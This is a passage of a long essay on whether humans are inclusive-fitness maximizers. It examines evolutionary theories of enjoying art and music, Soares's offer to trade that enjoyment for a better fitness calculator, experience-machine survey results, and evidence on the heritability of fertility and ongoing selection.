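Eiluned Pearce, Jacques Launay and Robin Dunbar tested part of this idea by following new adult-education classes for seven months. People in the singing classes grew close sooner than people in the craft or creative writing classes. The other classes had caught up by the end, so singing seems to help people make friends quickly, but they can also do so without it.

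The other paper, *Origins of Music in Credible Signaling* by Samuel Mehr, Max Krasnow, Gregory Bryant and Edward Hagen, criticizes the bonding theory. That theory doesn't explain why people would need music to feel close to their companions. If feeling close was useful, selection could have made people feel that way without hours of drumming. Mehr and colleagues propose that music began as a signal that is hard to fake. A group that sings and dances in perfect time must have practised together, so a rival group can infer that it would also fight together. A parent who sings to a baby shows that someone is nearby and paying attention, since it is hard to sing to one person while talking to another.

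Some evidence supports the part about babies. Constance Bainbridge, Mila Bertolo and colleagues played songs in unfamiliar languages to 144 American infants, and reported in 2021 that the infants relaxed more to lullabies than to other songs. Babies might relax to any slow, gentle sound, though, so this doesn't prove that they evolved to listen for an attentive parent. The theory also covers only a small part of what people now do with music. A string quartet has little in common with a war dance or a lullaby, and Mehr and colleagues attribute most of music's variety to culture. On their account, too, much of the pleasure people now get from music would be a by-product.

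### People who don't enjoy music

Some people get no pleasure from music, though they hear it perfectly well and enjoy other things. Psychologists call this specific musical anhedonia and usually estimate that around 3 to 5 per cent of people have it. In 2014 Ernest Mas-Herrero and colleagues tested a small group of such people. They could tell a happy tune from a sad one, but music didn't affect their heart rate and sweating as it did other people's. They reacted normally to a chance to win money.

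Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2025), in *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, studied the full range of music enjoyment. They gave 9,169 Swedish twins a questionnaire that asked, for example, how much music moved them and whether they sought out new music. Identical twins' scores had a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.24 for fraternal twins, who on average share only half of the genetic variation. Genetic differences accounted for an estimated 54 per cent of the variation in enjoyment. About 70 per cent of that genetic influence was separate from the genes that affected musical perception or general sensitivity to rewards.

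This result shows that the enjoyment of music can vary a good deal while the rest of the mind stays much the same. It doesn't prove that selection favoured the enjoyment of music. Dyslexia also runs in families and can affect people who are otherwise bright, yet writing is far too recent for people to have evolved a special ability to read.

Among the twins, enjoyment of art fell by only about 1.6 points between the ages of 37 and 64, on a scale from 20 to 100. If art is practice, and the pleasure exists to train young minds, we might expect it to fade once they are trained. Perhaps it falls more between childhood and middle age, but selection doesn't seem to have eliminated it in people who have little left to train.

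Being unable to enjoy music could slightly reduce people's fitness. People with musical anhedonia can work, marry and bring up children like anybody else, but nobody seems to have counted their children, and a small reduction would be hard to detect. If 4 per cent of Bignardi's sample had musical anhedonia, that would be about 370 people. Assuming that the number of children per person has a standard deviation of about 1.2, the margin of error on their average would be roughly 0.12 children either way, or 6 per cent of an average of two children. Over many generations, selection can act on much smaller differences.

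Mosing's results don't fill the gap either, because she and her colleagues measured musical ability, not enjoyment. In Bignardi's sample the correlation between enjoying music and perceiving it accurately was only 0.19, so plenty of people with a poor ear love music. Someone who has never enjoyed music is also in a different position from someone who stops enjoying it at forty and loses her choir and half her friends. And people who don't enjoy any music may still love novels and paintings, so we would learn little from even a good study of musical anhedonia about losing the enjoyment of all art.

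### The origin of a pleasure and its role as a motive

Even if one of these theories were entirely correct, it wouldn't show whether people are fitness maximizers. As with sexual desire, the history that explains a pleasure isn't a hidden motive for seeking it. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, a toddler's games train her mind, but she plays them because they are fun. The National Humanities Center's essay similarly concludes that if art evolved because it was useful, it would be a "primary and irreducible human need" with its own satisfaction, like hunger.

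Dutton seemed to worry that art would be less significant if it were a by-product. Kingsbury replies that the ability to write is a by-product too, and nobody thinks less of writing for that. Alexander Nehamas, who wrote the review in The American Scholar, also doubts that what pleases us today must please us because it was useful in the Stone Age.

If Pinker is right, that would not count against the maximizer hypothesis either, since a maximizer might find music pleasant by accident, just as it might find sweeteners pleasant. The corrected-belief test is more useful. Suppose a man of seventy who plays the piano alone every evening hears that music evolved to impress mates, and that no mate is listening. He might find this interesting, but it would be strange if he stopped playing because of it.

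The display theory comes closest to treating art as a means to something else. A teenager who takes up the guitar to impress girls, and drops it when they aren't impressed, wanted it as a means. The cartoonist Robert Crumb, asked whether every artist wants money, fame and beautiful lovers, put the lovers first, but wanting lovers is not the same as wanting descendants.

The origin of the enjoyment does matter for Soares's offer to swap it for a better fitness calculator, because the calculator would have to serve any function the enjoyment evolved to serve. If art is only a byproduct, like cheesecake, there is no function to replace, and the person saves the money spent on it. If art is practice, something else would have to get children to practise, though an adult might manage without. If it is a display, the calculator would have to work out when its owner should perform and whose performance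 to admire. Bonding might be the hardest function to replace. Someone could use the calculator to decide to join in the singing, but if the others can see that he isn't enjoying it, they may not feel any closer to him.

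## Would you give up the enjoyment of art for a better fitness calculator?

Whatever art did for our ancestors, a person who wanted only fitness would give up enjoying it for something that did the same job better. Soares imagined someone telling you that your pleasure in looking at things is an inefficient way to raise your fitness, and offering to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and moving works of art with a module. The module would do everything the enjoyment originally did, such as getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food, but it would use "mechanical reasoning that can see farther than your evolved heuristics". Soares wrote that he would refuse the offer.

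Potential mates might be less interested in someone who couldn't enjoy fine art, so Soares added that the offer also makes you more attractive, by exactly enough to cancel that loss. He asked readers who still wanted to refuse whether they were counting the children that they and their relatives would have, or defending an attachment to beautiful things.

His argument runs as follows:

1. A fitness maximizer accepts any trade that it expects to raise its inclusive genetic fitness, whatever else it loses.
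2. People who understood and believed the offer would expect it to raise their fitness.
3. Most of them would refuse it anyway.
4. So most people are not fitness maximizers.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and a fitness maximizer would by definition accept a swap that raised its fitness. Critics therefore have to argue that the swap wouldn't raise fitness, or that people who refuse it don't believe the offer or don't mean their answer. Soares's evidence that people would refuse was his own reaction and his expectation that readers would share it.

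### Children without genes, and a replacement for yourself

Soares added two more extreme cases. In one, your children will go on living as minds in computers, without DNA. Would you protest that this destroyed almost everything of value? Someone who cared only about copies of their genes would think it nearly as bad as the children's deaths. Most parents would want to know whether the children would still be themselves and be happy.

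Tekofsky answered in *Deprecated* that silicon would be fine as long as it didn't break the continuity between the generations of her family. Her answer is hard to reconcile with a concern for genes as such, though this assumes that fitness is about DNA rather than any information that gets copied, a disputable assumption.

In the other case, someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to build the entity that would best spread your genes. A fitness maximizer should consider this "practically the best offer that anyone could ever make", but most people would be horrified.

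They might be horrified simply because they don't want to die, so Soares compared the gene-spreading replacement with a different one. He said he would leap at the chance to be killed and replaced by something that used his atoms to pursue what he would want if he knew more and had thought for longer. If he would die for that replacement but not for the gene-spreading one, fear of death can't be his whole objection. But he also expected the replacement that shared his values to bring him back before long, and someone who expects to be revived hasn't really agreed to die. A more familiar example is that few parents who would die to save their child would also die so that a clinic could use their eggs or sperm to create a thousand children they would never meet.

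Tekofsky turned this offer down too, and joked that refusing made her a mediocre optimizer. She added that if everyone who accepted it had 100 descendants, or even 10, their line would soon make up most of humanity. That could be true if willingness to accept is heritable, but it concerns how selection would change future people, not what people want now.

### Surgery, pills and a genie

Tekofsky thought people would refuse the original offer mainly because it involves a stranger operating on their brain. In real life such a surgeon would probably harm them, and she doubted people could put this fear aside for a hypothetical story. She therefore replaced the operation with three pills. The first makes you crave the foods your body needs and makes unhealthy food taste horrible. The second lets you recognize and enjoy surroundings that are good for your health. The third lets you suppress your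 dislike of an unhealthy home or workplace if you are convinced that living with it will help you find a suitable partner. She expected most people to take at least one.

Perhaps they would, but better health is useful for almost any aim, and the food pill replaces old pleasures with new ones. One commenter who was trying to lose weight said they would take it to save willpower, feel better and live longer, and that having more children "was not even on my mind". People who take GLP-1 drugs to lose weight seem to have similar reasons.

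Two more of Tekofsky's pills are closer to Soares's offer, because they remove the enjoyment of "frivolous sensory experiences". In exchange, one lets you detect health problems in a possible mate that could affect your children, including problems no medical test can find. The other shows you exactly how any environment would harm you. She expected these pills to be less popular. She thought they would be worth taking if you had a wide choice of mates and places to live, tended to choose badly, and had other ways to keep your spirits up. A maximizer would reason this way, comparing what the pill adds to fitness with what it takes away. It is less clear that people offered the pill would do the same.

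In Tekofsky's last variant, a genie has found a mate who is perfect for you in every way but will die in convulsions if exposed to fine art. She claimed that the vast majority of single people would want to meet this person, and concluded that we don't care about fine art that much.

She is probably right about what people would do, but they would do it for love. They would also keep their enjoyment of sunsets, and could visit galleries alone. If the genie then said that the perfect mate was infertile, many single people would still want to meet them, but a fitness maximizer would lose interest.

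Tekofsky also thought that many people who struggle to find a mate would accept Soares's offer once it included the change to their attractiveness. But that change only makes up for the harm that losing the enjoyment of art would do to their chances with potential mates, so those chances would be no better than before.

One commenter declined the surgery, the pills and the genie because all three words just meant "somehow". Tekofsky replied that she had probably overestimated how many people would accept her variants, but she still expected more people to accept them than the original.

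She eventually withdrew the essay's title and its main claim for several reasons. She had used "optimizer" in its looser, everyday sense and relied on her inner sense of living for her bloodline, which she thought Soares had overlooked. The commenters' examples persuaded her that this was a matter of degree, since she wouldn't take every possible step to multiply her genes. One example, Gwern Branwen's point about fertility doctors and surrogates, surprised her because she had assumed that surrogacy was mostly illegal. She had also thought Soares was saying that people could never become maximizers, but found that other readers agreed people might eventually become them.

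None of these reasons affects her complaints about the thought experiment itself. Those could be correct even if nobody is a fitness maximizer.

### Would losing art lower your fitness?

When Soares asked whether readers were defending an attachment, Tekofsky said she was defending hers to "emotional regulation". Looking at beautiful things is an easy way to cheer up or calm down, and people in a better mood cope better with hardship. She thought most people would lose more fitness by giving this up than they would gain by being better judges of mates and places.

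If so, the swap wouldn't raise fitness, and a maximizer would be right to refuse it. The objection is plausible, since someone who became depressed might stop looking for a partner or have trouble caring for children. But Tekofsky gave no estimate of the effect.

Soares could answer that the module does everything the enjoyment originally did, which may have included keeping people cheerful. If cheerfulness is only a lucky side effect, he could deal with it as he dealt with mates, by adding an equally effective source of good moods. Anyone who refused only because of their mood should then accept. Some would, but others would probably hesitate, because feeling content in front of a blank wall isn't the same as enjoying a view of the mountains.

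Even a person who really refuses because of their mood may not be a maximizer. Suppose the module would leave you a little gloomy for life but would still give you two more grandchildren, after allowing for any harm the gloom did to your chances. A maximizer would accept, so someone who refuses because of the gloom wants to feel well for its own sake.

### A maximizer might also say no

Martin Randall's point that true fitness maximizers would mostly deny being maximizers applies to Soares's offer too. Saying yes could put off friends and mates, so the maximizer hypothesis implies that most people will say no. Randall concluded more generally that you can't find out what an intelligent being wants by asking what it would do in imaginary situations.

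Another commenter, Alex Flint, replied that people can still ask themselves the question in private. Randall answered that people are imperfect liars, so a maximizer might do better by believing its own denials and by avoiding the question if it suspected the answer would be unacceptable. Flint found this interesting but thought people could still find the courage to look honestly at what they care about.

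Randall is right that a refusal is weak evidence. Suppose 95 per cent of maximizers would refuse in order to keep up appearances, and 99 per cent of other people would refuse sincerely. A refusal then multiplies the odds that someone is not a maximizer by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.

But his argument works much less well for what people do in private. A man who secretly wanted descendants above all could tell his friends that the module was repulsive, then go home and fill in a sperm bank's questionnaire. Self-deception doesn't explain much either. If a man sincerely believes that he loves beauty, feels that love and acts on it when he is alone, a hidden wish for fitness explains very little of what he does.

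Introspection can also mislead people in the opposite direction. Flint observed that once people decide they are optimizing for something, it is hard to get them to notice experiences that don't fit. He wrote that many young adults wrongly believe money is their ultimate goal, and that by the end of their lives they behave more as though it were. The same could happen to someone who decides that she lives for her bloodline.

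### What people say about the experience machine

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar refusal. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and asked whether you should plug in for life. He was arguing against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing that is good for us in itself. If hedonism were true, people would have every reason to plug in, but he expected them to refuse. Like Nozick, Soares offers people more of the one thing they are supposed to want, and treats a refusal as a sign that they want something else as well.

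Nobody seems to have polled people on Soares's offer, but several researchers have polled them on Nozick's. Dan Weijers reported in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) that 66 of the 79 first-year students he asked (84 per cent) chose to stay in reality.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34 per cent of Weijers's students who refused the machine gave reasons that contradicted the terms of the story, for instance that the machine might break down. In a 2018 survey by Guido Löhr, similar mistakes affected 39 per cent of the laypeople who chose reality and 46 per cent of the philosophers. So Tekofsky had good reason to doubt that people can trust an offer just because they are told to, and training in philosophy doesn't seem to help. Still, if we exclude the students who contradicted the story, about 44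 refused and 13 accepted, so 77 per cent chose reality.

The method of delivery also seems to matter. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent of people would enter the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pill only changes how people feel and doesn't cut them off from the real world. Tekofsky's pills have the same weakness as a test, because they replace the surgery with something less frightening but also change what people gain and lose.

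### How much of the refusal is attachment to the status quo?

People tend to prefer things as they are, even when a change would be better, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. To see how far it explained the refusals, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in a study published in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life had been a program in an experience machine, and to say whether they wanted to unplug. If people refuse to enter the machine because they value reality, about as many should want to leave it.

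The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent of the students who heard nothing about their real life chose reality. The figure was 13 per cent when the real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. The Internet Encyclopedia uses the 13 per cent figure to show how much the reversal changes people's answers, which is misleading because almost anybody would want to avoid prison.

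The 54 per cent is the better figure to compare with the 84 per cent who refused to enter Weijers's machine. The difference of 30 percentage points roughly indicates the effect of the status quo. It is rough because De Brigard didn't test Nozick's original question on his own students, and he gave each version to only 24 of them, so one student changes the result by about four points.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine, and he had to choose between them permanently. About 45 per cent of students thought reality would be best for him.

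The share choosing reality was therefore about 40 points lower than in the original version. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) divides this difference into three parts. Removing distractions from the story accounted for 16 points, having participants choose for a stranger accounted for 12, and giving that stranger a life already divided between the two accounted for another 12. An earlier run of the last comparison, with different students, also found a gap of about 12 points. By this measure, preference for the status quo explains only about a seventh of the original refusals.

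Even that part may not be irrational. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that people who leave a life lose particular people and places they care about. Weijers later asked 140 Americans about entering a machine, and 58 per cent refused. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and only 32 per cent of that group refused. Apparently, people want to keep their lives largely because of who is in them. This matters less for Soares's offer, since his module would leave your friends where they are. But someone who could no longer enjoy galleries might see less of the friends who go to them.

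If 84 per cent of people refused Soares's offer, and the status quo accounted for 12 to 30 points of that, between 54 and 72 per cent would still refuse for other reasons. This is a guess. The real starting figure might be quite different, because Soares's offer removes one kind of pleasure, while Nozick's removes a person from the world.

Status quo bias also helps hedonists more than it helps anyone who thinks people are fitness maximizers. If people refuse Nozick's machine out of inertia, their refusal doesn't show that they value reality, and hedonism may still be true. Refusing Soares's module out of inertia likewise doesn't show that people value art, but it does mean they are choosing on some basis other than fitness.

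A defender could say that the inertia is a sensible rule for a maximizer with limited knowledge, since most changes to a working mind do harm. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests that people may also be avoiding risk. But a cautious maximizer would want to know more about the module and would accept it once the risks were low enough, rather than be glad of an excuse to refuse.

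### Reversing Soares's offer

In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to detect status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, such as human intelligence. We then ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect that they prefer it because they are used to it.

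In Soares's offer, the quantity that changes is how much you enjoy beautiful things. Most people wouldn't give up that enjoyment for a better fitness calculator. Ordinary behaviour suggests that many would accept somewhat more of it, even if it made them slightly worse at judging what was good for their fitness. People take courses in art history and spend evenings learning to like opera, and few of them consider how this will affect their reproductive success. If they would welcome more enjoyment but refuse to have less, a preference for the status quo doesn't explain their refusal.

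Bostrom and Ord also described a double reversal test, in which something first pushes the quantity away from its present level. Imagine that ten years ago a virus removed your enjoyment of scenery and art but made you an excellent judge of what raises your fitness. You have got used to the change and are in good spirits. A cure would now bring back your enjoyment and take away your improved judgment. A fitness maximizer and someone attached only to the status quo would both refuse the cure, but someone who values the enjoyment would want it back.

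The two tests are useful together because a maximizer and a lover of art would each accept either Soares's offer or the cure and refuse the other, while a person who merely dislikes change would refuse both.

### A cleaner version

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, improved on the earlier studies by making the two lives equally happy. He gave 81 people a version of the story about Boris in which either choice would start a new life, and 73 of them (90 per cent) thought Boris should choose the real life.

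The Internet Encyclopedia considers the study badly flawed because people couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland had partly dealt with this by asking people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. The result suggests that people give reality some weight, but it can't show how much, because even someone who thinks reality hardly matters will choose it when they give up nothing by doing so.

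A similar test for fitness would have to ask people about themselves. Fitness is relative, so a maximizer would want an unrelated stranger to have fewer descendants and might give him bad advice.

Suppose a harmless condition has switched your enjoyment of art and scenery on and off throughout your adult life, so that you have had it for half that time. The condition is about to settle permanently, and you have to choose whether to keep the enjoyment or lose it. Doctors have followed thousands of people with the condition for decades and found both outcomes equally safe. Either way, you will be just as cheerful, healthy, attractive and close to your friends, and you will have the same children and grandchildren. Nobody will know what you chose, and you will forget having chosen.

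If you choose to live without the enjoyment of art, you will have some extra great-grandchildren, all born after your death and as happy as anyone else. Other families will have that many fewer children, so you can't accept in order to add happy people to the world. Researchers would offer each group a different number of extra great-grandchildren, such as none, one, ten or a thousand, and would let people answer that they didn't mind either way.

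If both lives led to the same number of great-grandchildren, a fitness maximizer would have no preference between them. People who chose to keep the enjoyment of art would show that it matters to them apart from its effects on their mood and fitness, though perhaps only a little.

A maximizer would give up the enjoyment for one extra great-grandchild, so anyone who believed the story and kept the enjoyment would not be a maximizer. Nobody seems to have tested this, but most people probably would not give up enjoying music and mountains for one descendant they would never meet.

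Some people might refuse to give up the enjoyment of art for one great-grandchild but accept for ten or a thousand. They would have at least two final values, and the number at which they changed their minds would show how they weighed them against each other. If somebody refused even a thousand, researchers could ask whether they would pay ten dollars for the thousand instead. Refusing to pay would mean they care very little about unseen descendants. Someone who would pay does care about them, but much less than about beauty.

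People who agreed to give up the enjoyment of art for a single extra great-grandchild might be maximizers, or they might just be indifferent to art or proud of the family line. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could offer the extra great-grandchildren to the person's sister instead, which should be worth half as much by Hamilton's rule. They could also replace art with something people value more, such as the pleasure of their own children's company. A maximizer would give up even that pleasure if the trade increased their fitness.

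## Would a small change to human psychology raise fitness a great deal?

Soares raised what he called a reasonable objection to his own argument, that no psychologically small change would dramatically raise a person's inclusive genetic fitness, because evolution should already have gathered "that low-hanging fruit". Such a change alters one taste, drive or aversion and leaves the rest of the mind as it was. For example, if a slightly weaker love of music had led to many more descendants, people with a weaker love of music would have replaced everyone else long ago.

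Someone who thinks people are fitness maximizers could argue that if nobody can name a small change that would make people much fitter, then their enjoyment of art and food doesn't show that they are wasting opportunities. Their minds would already be about as good at spreading genes as small changes could make them.

The objection does not apply to Soares's offer, because replacing a whole family of pleasures with a reasoning module is a large change, and selection may never have had a chance to produce such a module. The nearest small change would be to enjoy art less, with nothing in place of the lost enjoyment, and this might well lower fitness if the enjoyment has a function. Soares can therefore accept the objection and keep his example, since refusing the module still shows what a person wants. The objection is also doubtful, at least in modern conditions.

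### What counts as small?

A small genetic change can have a large effect on the mind. People who inherit two broken copies of a gene called SCN9A can't feel pain, and many of them injure themselves badly as children. Conversely, liking music and being indifferent to it are fairly similar states of mind, but such differences usually depend on thousands of gene variants with tiny effects.

We can expect selection to have made a change only if mutations could produce it in steps, each making its carriers slightly fitter. Some small psychological changes don't meet this condition. The intermediate stages may be harmful, or every mutation that produces the change may also disrupt something else.

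Alex Turner, who argued that genes can't easily attach feelings to learned ideas, discussed the objection in a comment under Soares's post. He thought it was false if "small" means a direct adjustment to a high-level trait, such as how likely someone is to cheat given what they know about their resources and opportunities to mate. He doesn't believe selection can optimize such traits directly, so there may be small adjustments that would raise fitness a lot but that selection has never made.

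This is a good reply, but it is easy to take too far. Selection can act on a trait without a gene that specifies it, as long as people with more of the trait have more children and pass some of it on to them. Genes can influence how faithful people are through their temperament or sex drive without containing any idea of fidelity. But a variant that makes people more faithful by weakening their sex drive will also affect their marriages. A small change could therefore be useful in itself even though every genetic way of producing it has side effects that cancel the benefit.

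### Why hasn't selection made the change already?

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, developed a way to think about such cases. For any drug or other technology that might improve human abilities, they ask why people haven't already evolved the improvement. They accept three kinds of answer: conditions have changed, people value something other than fitness, or evolution couldn't produce the improvement. If none of these applies, they suspect that the improvement has a hidden drawback.

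The answer about values explains why people welcome contraception even though they never evolved a way to turn off their fertility, but it can't explain why selection would fail to produce a change that raises fitness. It also assumes that people have aims other than fitness, so relying on it here would be circular. The remaining explanations are changed conditions and the limits of evolution.

Changed conditions are the simpler explanation. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) notes that people used to need reserves of body fat but are now better off with money in the bank.

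Evolution is limited in several ways. Living cells can't build some useful things, such as a titanium skeleton. Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small available change would improve, though a very different design might be better. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of the appendix. Before surgery, appendicitis often killed young people, so humans might have been better off without an appendix. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so people with genes for a slightly smaller one would have died more often, and selection couldn't remove the organ in a single step.

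Evolution can also be too slow. Bostrom and Sandberg report that a useful mutation present in 0.01 per cent of a population takes 92 generations, or 2,300 years, to reach half the population if it gives a 10 per cent advantage in fitness. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, it takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years. They describe the mutation as recessive, meaning that only people with two copies benefit, but their figures fit a mutation that helps people with one copy. A recessive mutation would take about a thousand times as long, because at first almost nobody would have two copies.

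The ability to digest milk in adulthood is an example of this delay. Selection has favoured it among dairy-farming peoples for 5,000 to 10,000 years, yet according to Bostrom and colleagues only about 35 per cent of the world's adults have it. Reliable contraception and sperm banks have existed for only a few generations. It is therefore reasonable to expect that selection has already made the easy improvements that would have helped people throughout the Stone Age, but not those that help only now.

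### Five small changes

The table applies this reasoning to five changes, each to a single desire or aversion. The entries are judgments, and some are much less certain than others.

| Change | Likely effect in ancestral conditions | Likely effect today | Side costs | Could genes specify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger desire for children | Small, or harmful if it led to births too close together | Large increase in fitness | Less time and money for each child | Yes, indirectly and by degrees |
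| Disgust at contraception | Almost none | Increase, possibly large | Births at bad times, conflict with partners, more infections if it extends to condoms | Not directly, but perhaps through a broader aversion or loyalty |
| Pleasure in donating sperm or eggs | None | Large increase for accepted men while the taste is rare, less for women | Few for men; discomfort and medical risk for women | Very unlikely |
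| Weaker reward from sweetness when full | Harmful where food often ran short | Small increase at most | Smaller reserves in illness or famine | Yes |
| Less interest in art | Unknown, because the function of art is disputed | Probably close to none | Worse moods, fewer shared activities | Yes, at least for music |

The desire for children is the most important case. A forager who kept every newborn could lose an older child as a result, so a stronger desire might have left her with fewer surviving children. Today nearly all children in rich countries survive, and in the Swedish study larger families were associated with higher fitness. If a couple who would have stopped at two wanted a third child slightly more, and so had one, they would have 50 per cent more children. This modest change to one desire would have a huge effect on their fitness by the standards of natural selection.

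Disgust at contraception could have a similar effect, but genes would have trouble producing it, since pills, condoms and coils don't look or smell alike. A commenter on *Deprecated* suggested that selection might instead favour people who attach themselves strongly to communities with large families, such as the Mormons or the Amish, by responding to cues that reliably go with those communities. The Amish discourage contraception, and their numbers grew from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024, with very few converts. Most of this growth is due to large families and a culture that keeps most of the children. But if the people who stay differ genetically from those who leave, selection could strengthen the tendency to stay. Their descendants would then love a way of life that leads to large families, rather than fitness itself.

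A man who enjoyed donating sperm would also gain a lot. The rough estimate earlier, which allows for the risk of rejection, was about 0.8 extra children. The advantage depends on few other men sharing his taste, because clinics need only a limited amount of sperm. It isn't obvious how genes could produce the taste. They already make ejaculation pleasant, but the pleasure doesn't depend on where the sperm goes.

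Bostrom and Sandberg call a sweet tooth "maladaptive" in rich societies, but their evidence concerns illness and death. As the research on weight and family size showed, something that harms health may have little effect on fitness. Suppose a genetic variant that weakened the response to sweetness kept one carrier in twenty from becoming obese in youth, and those people had, on average, half a child more as a result. The average gain across all carriers would be 0.025 children, or a little over 1 per cent of a two-child family.

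A weaker interest in art would probably raise fitness even less. Someone who lost interest in concerts but kept all their other desires might spend the evenings gardening or working late, since losing a pleasure doesn't make a person care more about descendants. Because nobody is sure why people enjoy art, Bostrom and Sandberg would advise us to suspect that weakening this interest has a hidden downside.

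The objection therefore seems sound for art and fairly sound for food, but wrong about reproduction. Its failure there means it supports the maximizer hypothesis less, because wanting more children is the change a fitness maximizer would make most readily.

### How fast could selection act?

If a stronger desire for children now raises fitness so much, it should become more common. Animal breeders have a simple formula for predicting how fast this happens, known as the breeder's equation:

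R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is a trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus its average in the whole population. R, the response, is how much the population's average changes in the next generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that is due to additive genetic effects, which parents pass on to their children.

If the heritability of the desire for children is 0.2, and parents, counted in this way, are 0.3 standard deviations above average in it, the average desire rises by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 standard deviations per generation. At that rate it rises by one standard deviation in about 17 generations, or about 500 years at 30 years per generation. Someone with an average desire for children at the start would by then be among the 16 per cent with the weakest desire.

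These figures are illustrative, and the selection differential is fairly generous. If people have two children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2, a differential of 0.3 requires a correlation of 0.5 between how much people want children and how many they have. A correlation of 0.25 would halve the response and double the time. The calculation also assumes that the same kinds of people keep having larger families for centuries, whatever happens to housing, religion or medicine.

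The correlation between the desire for children and the number of children people have gives some idea of how much a change in that desire would affect fitness. If the correlation is 0.5 and reflects cause and effect, and the standard deviation in number of children is 1.2, a person one standard deviation above average in the desire for children has 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 more children than average. With an average of two children, that is an advantage of 30 per cent, three times the larger of the two advantages in Bostrom and Sandberg's example.

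### Is the number of children heritable?

*The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews the evidence that genes influence how many children people have. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. He concluded that the heritability of fertility was about 0.4. The figure for grandmothers is about half the figure for mothers, as we would expect if the effect were genetic, but families also pass on their religion and their ideas about family size.

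Twin studies can partly separate the influence of genes from that of the family environment siblings share. In countries with low birth rates, estimates of the heritability of the number of children people have mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.4. For the number people want, consider ideal or expect to have, estimates range from 0.24 to 0.76. In most studies, genes accounted for more of the variation than the shared family environment did.

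Heritability estimates have also changed over time. Among Danish women born between 1870 and 1910, heritability rose from close to zero before birth rates fell to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 while they were falling. Collins and Page explain that selection tends to remove genetic differences that strongly affect reproduction, since the less successful variants die out. We should therefore expect low heritability if selection had already made the easy improvements. When people began to limit their families, genetic differences in what they wanted started to affect how many children they had, so new easy improvements became possible.

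The early figures could also be low because infertility and early deaths caused much of the variation in family size, which would have made genetic differences in people's desires harder to detect. But such a large increase in heritability over a few decades is hard to reconcile with the idea that selection had already removed these differences.

In Denmark, people with at least four siblings made up 8.8 per cent of those born in 1968 and 1969, but had 15.1 per cent of the children born to that group by the end of 1994. They were only about 26 by then, so part of the difference may be that people from large families start having children earlier.

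### A forecast for 2100

Collins and Page added the breeder's equation to the United Nations' population model to see how fertility would change if the number of children people have were heritable. They assumed a heritability of 0.3 and generations of 30 years. Their median forecast for the world in 2095–2100 was 2.21 births per woman, compared with 1.82 in the standard model. For North America, it was 2.67, compared with 1.85.

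The selection differential in Collins and Page's model arises because the average child comes from a larger family than the average adult creates. A family with six children contributes six people to the next generation, while a childless couple contributes none. Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when events happen independently at a constant average rate. Under that assumption the gap is always exactly one child, so if adults have 1.8 children on average, the average child grows up in a family with 2.8 children. Multiplying the gap by 0.3 gives an increase of 0.3 births per woman in each generation.

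This is probably too fast. Family sizes in rich countries often vary less than a Poisson distribution implies. The gap equals the variance divided by the mean, so with an average of two children and a standard deviation of 1.2, it is 1.44 ÷ 2 = 0.72. With a heritability of 0.2, the average in one of the reviews that Collins and Page cite, the increase would be 0.14 births per woman, less than half the earlier estimate.

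Recent experience doesn't fit a steady rise, since the American rate fell from about 2.1 births per woman in 2007 to about 1.6 in 2023. Selection could still be operating, because people with a stronger genetic inclination to have children may be having more than their neighbours while costs, customs and later marriage reduce the number for everyone. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will evolution undo the demographic transition* calls the predicted recovery highly plausible but not proven, because the model relies on strong assumptions. *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog, cites other research that projects birth rates far below replacement when heritability is ignored.

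Cultural inheritance could act faster than genes, as the Amish show, but it can also fail. Suppose the women in a religious group have 1.25 daughters each, and 70 per cent of the daughters stay and have equally large families. Each woman then has only 0.875 successors, and the group shrinks unless it attracts converts.

### What does selection favour now?

Researchers can now look for selection directly in genes. In 2015 Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated that common gene variants accounted for about 10 per cent of the differences in how many children women had. This is less than most twin studies suggest, partly because the method misses rare variants.

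In a 2023 study of 785,604 people of European ancestry, Iain Mathieson, Felix Day and colleagues found 43 places in the genome where variants were associated with number of children or with childlessness. Many of these were connected with the timing of puberty, age at first birth, sex hormones, or menopause. Variants in one gene were associated with having more children but also with a shorter reproductive lifespan. This kind of drawback can prevent an apparently useful change from spreading.

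Measured changes have been slow. In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues reported that among about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, people with higher genetic scores for educational attainment had fewer children. The average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, or 0.03 per 30-year generation. That is half the rate in the illustrative calculation, although the score captured only some of the relevant genes. The Framingham study described earlier predicted that after ten generations women would have their first child about five months earlier.

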